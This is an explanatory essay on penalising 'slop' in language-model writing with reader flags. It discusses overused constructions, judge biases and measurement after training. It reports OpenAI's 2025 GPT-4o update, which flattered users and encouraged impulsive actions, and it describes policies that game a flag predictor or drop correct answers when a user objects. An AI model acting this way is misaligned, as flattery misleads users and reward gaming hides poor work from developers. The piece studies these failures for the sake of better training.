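Antislop improves phrasing but doesn't fix a lack of content. An empty paragraph can be written in words that people use all the time, which would have ratios near 1. The results also depend on the human text used for comparison, which for phrases was Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg books. Paech and colleagues warn that the method could suppress legitimate dialects and minority styles, and recommend that people review the list before using it.

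### When "not X but Y" is useful

Even an overused construction can be the right choice. "The bottleneck is not the CPU but the disk" helps a user who has just replaced the CPU and seen no improvement, but the contrast is pointless if nobody has mentioned the CPU. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction for the Mandarin version of the construction in answers from five commercial models. The models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers.

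A language model labeled 307 of the models' uses of the correction, and the researchers audited the labels. The correction served a purpose in 46% of cases, was accurate but unnecessary in 53%, and was defective in 1%. In a small sample of 33 human uses, 64% served a purpose and 33% were unnecessary. A penalty that eliminated the construction from the models' answers would therefore remove many useful sentences along with the unnecessary ones.

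Existing judges wouldn't prevent this. Three of the five reward models tested scored "not X but Y" higher than "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of the cases where the correction was unnecessary, excluding ties. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured keeping the construction about equally whether or not the context called for it. Readers can tell when a correction is pointless, but a flag on a whole post doesn't show which sentence they objected to. Readers who have learned to see the construction as a sign of AI may also flag posts where it is useful.

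The phrase "rather than" became seven times as frequent in language-processing papers between 2019 and 2026, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers labelled individual uses without knowing their year, and found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, compared with about one in ten from 2026. They seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, but each found at least one in about half of the 2026 papers. A flag on a whole text could record this sort of irritation, which builds up over many sentences.

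Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that correcting a model's use of "rather than" would lead it to draw the same kind of contrast in another form. When the model GPT-6-sol revised papers it had written from 2019 abstracts, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. This is only weak evidence of substitution, because nobody had penalized "rather than" and the model seldom replaced one form with the other in the same sentence.

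The source of the habit is also uncertain. Peng and colleagues found that the Mandarin construction became more frequent after preference training in both open model families they could check. But Zamaraeva and colleagues found no such increase for "rather than" in Tülu 3, one of those two families.

Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, argues that developers should aim for the human rate of emphatic corrections in each genre rather than zero. In a small English sample, models used these corrections about twice as often as human orators but a fifth as often as people answering questions informally online. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict adjustment for the number of genres tested.

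Boggia also tried to train the habit out of a model writing in Italian. DPO on 570 preference pairs slightly raised the rate, from 60 to 69 per 10,000 words. Training the model to imitate plain rewrites cut it from 75 to 1.7, well below the human rates of about 12 for argument and 14 for oratory. In a follow-up, applying the change from imitation training at three-quarters strength brought the rate in argumentative essays to 12.3 but left speeches with no such corrections. A slop penalty could overshoot in the same way if the predictor treats every use as a fault, because the policy would still raise its score by removing more of them.

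### OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up and thumbs-down

OpenAI has used quick reactions from users as a reward, with bad results. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the clicks from that of the update's other changes, which included how the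 model used memory and recent data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the model anyway because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of reaction that the new reward encouraged, so this one was poorly suited to revealing the problem.

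Slop flags should encourage flattery less than these clicks do. A slop button records only complaints, so people can't use it to reward flattery directly, as they can with a thumbs-up. Flags on a public site also come mostly from people the text doesn't address, who have little reason to enjoy praise meant for someone else. Their flags might even discourage gushing.

The second advantage disappears if the flags come from a chatbot's own users. A user who is told their business plan is brilliant probably won't flag the answer as careless, but might flag an accurate list of the plan's flaws.

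Any added signal can also outweigh the rest of the reward. For example, an accurate answer that is longer and more cautious than a wrong one could score lower overall because the model predicting flags rates it as more likely to be flagged.

### The same mistake in three uses

A mistake in the flags does much more damage in a reward than in a data filter. Suppose 5% of a developer's training texts are in the careful style of second-language writers, and a filter based on flags wrongly discards 30% of those texts and nothing else. The style's share of the training texts falls to about 3.6%. Suppose instead that a model uses the style in 5% of its answers, and a slop predictor rates those answers 30 percentage points more likely to be flagged than the rest. With λ at 1 and β at 0.1, the fully trained model would in theory use the style in about 0.3% of its answers.

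| Use | Effect of a mistake in the flags | How a developer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Training amplifies it, and the policy may exploit errors that didn't matter before | Compare policies trained with and without the penalty |
| Data filter | The model sees less of some kinds of writing | Read a sample of the discarded texts |
| Held-out evaluation | One model looks better or worse than it is | Compare the flags with blind ratings |

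A held-out evaluation uses flags that the developer never trains on. It carries the least risk, because a misleading result doesn't change any model unless the developer acts on it. But repeated use can turn it into a weak form of training.

Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model and readers would flag 10% of the answers from every one of them. With 1,000 answers per version, the lowest flag rate would be about 8.2% by chance alone. If the versions did differ, choosing the lowest rate would also favour the version that best avoided readers' prejudices. The developer should therefore use new prompts and new readers for the final comparison.

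### What to measure after training

To find out what a slop penalty did, a developer needs a second policy trained in the same way without it. Both should answer the same prompts. Several of the following measurements come from Lamparth and colleagues, and the rest follow from the particular problems with slop flags:

- Blind ratings of quality, from people whose flags played no part in training. They should score substance, accuracy and how well the answer suits the request separately.
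- Flags from new readers. If the predicted flag rate falls from 30% to 11% but new readers still flag 28% of the answers, the policy has mostly learned to satisfy the predictor.
- Accuracy on open-ended questions, stated confidence, and how often the policy abandons a correct answer when a user objects.
- Length, formatting and hedging for each type of request. An unchanged average length could conceal shorter legal memos and longer small talk.
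- The frequency of common constructions compared with human writing in the same genre, including constructions that nobody had complained about before training.
- The spread of reward scores with and without the penalty. If the penalty halved every difference between scores, it wouldn't change any ranking, but training would proceed as if the brake were twice as strong.
- Results for several penalty strengths and at least two unrelated starting models. If a weaker penalty improves quality and the full one lowers it, the full penalty was too strong. If no strength helps, the penalty may be removing something useful.

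Even a long checklist covers only the features someone thought to include. Lamparth and colleagues recommend describing a clean result as "no substitution within the measured panel". Experienced people should also read the answers without a checklist, since OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with GPT-4o that the company's measurements had missed. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when the measurements look good.
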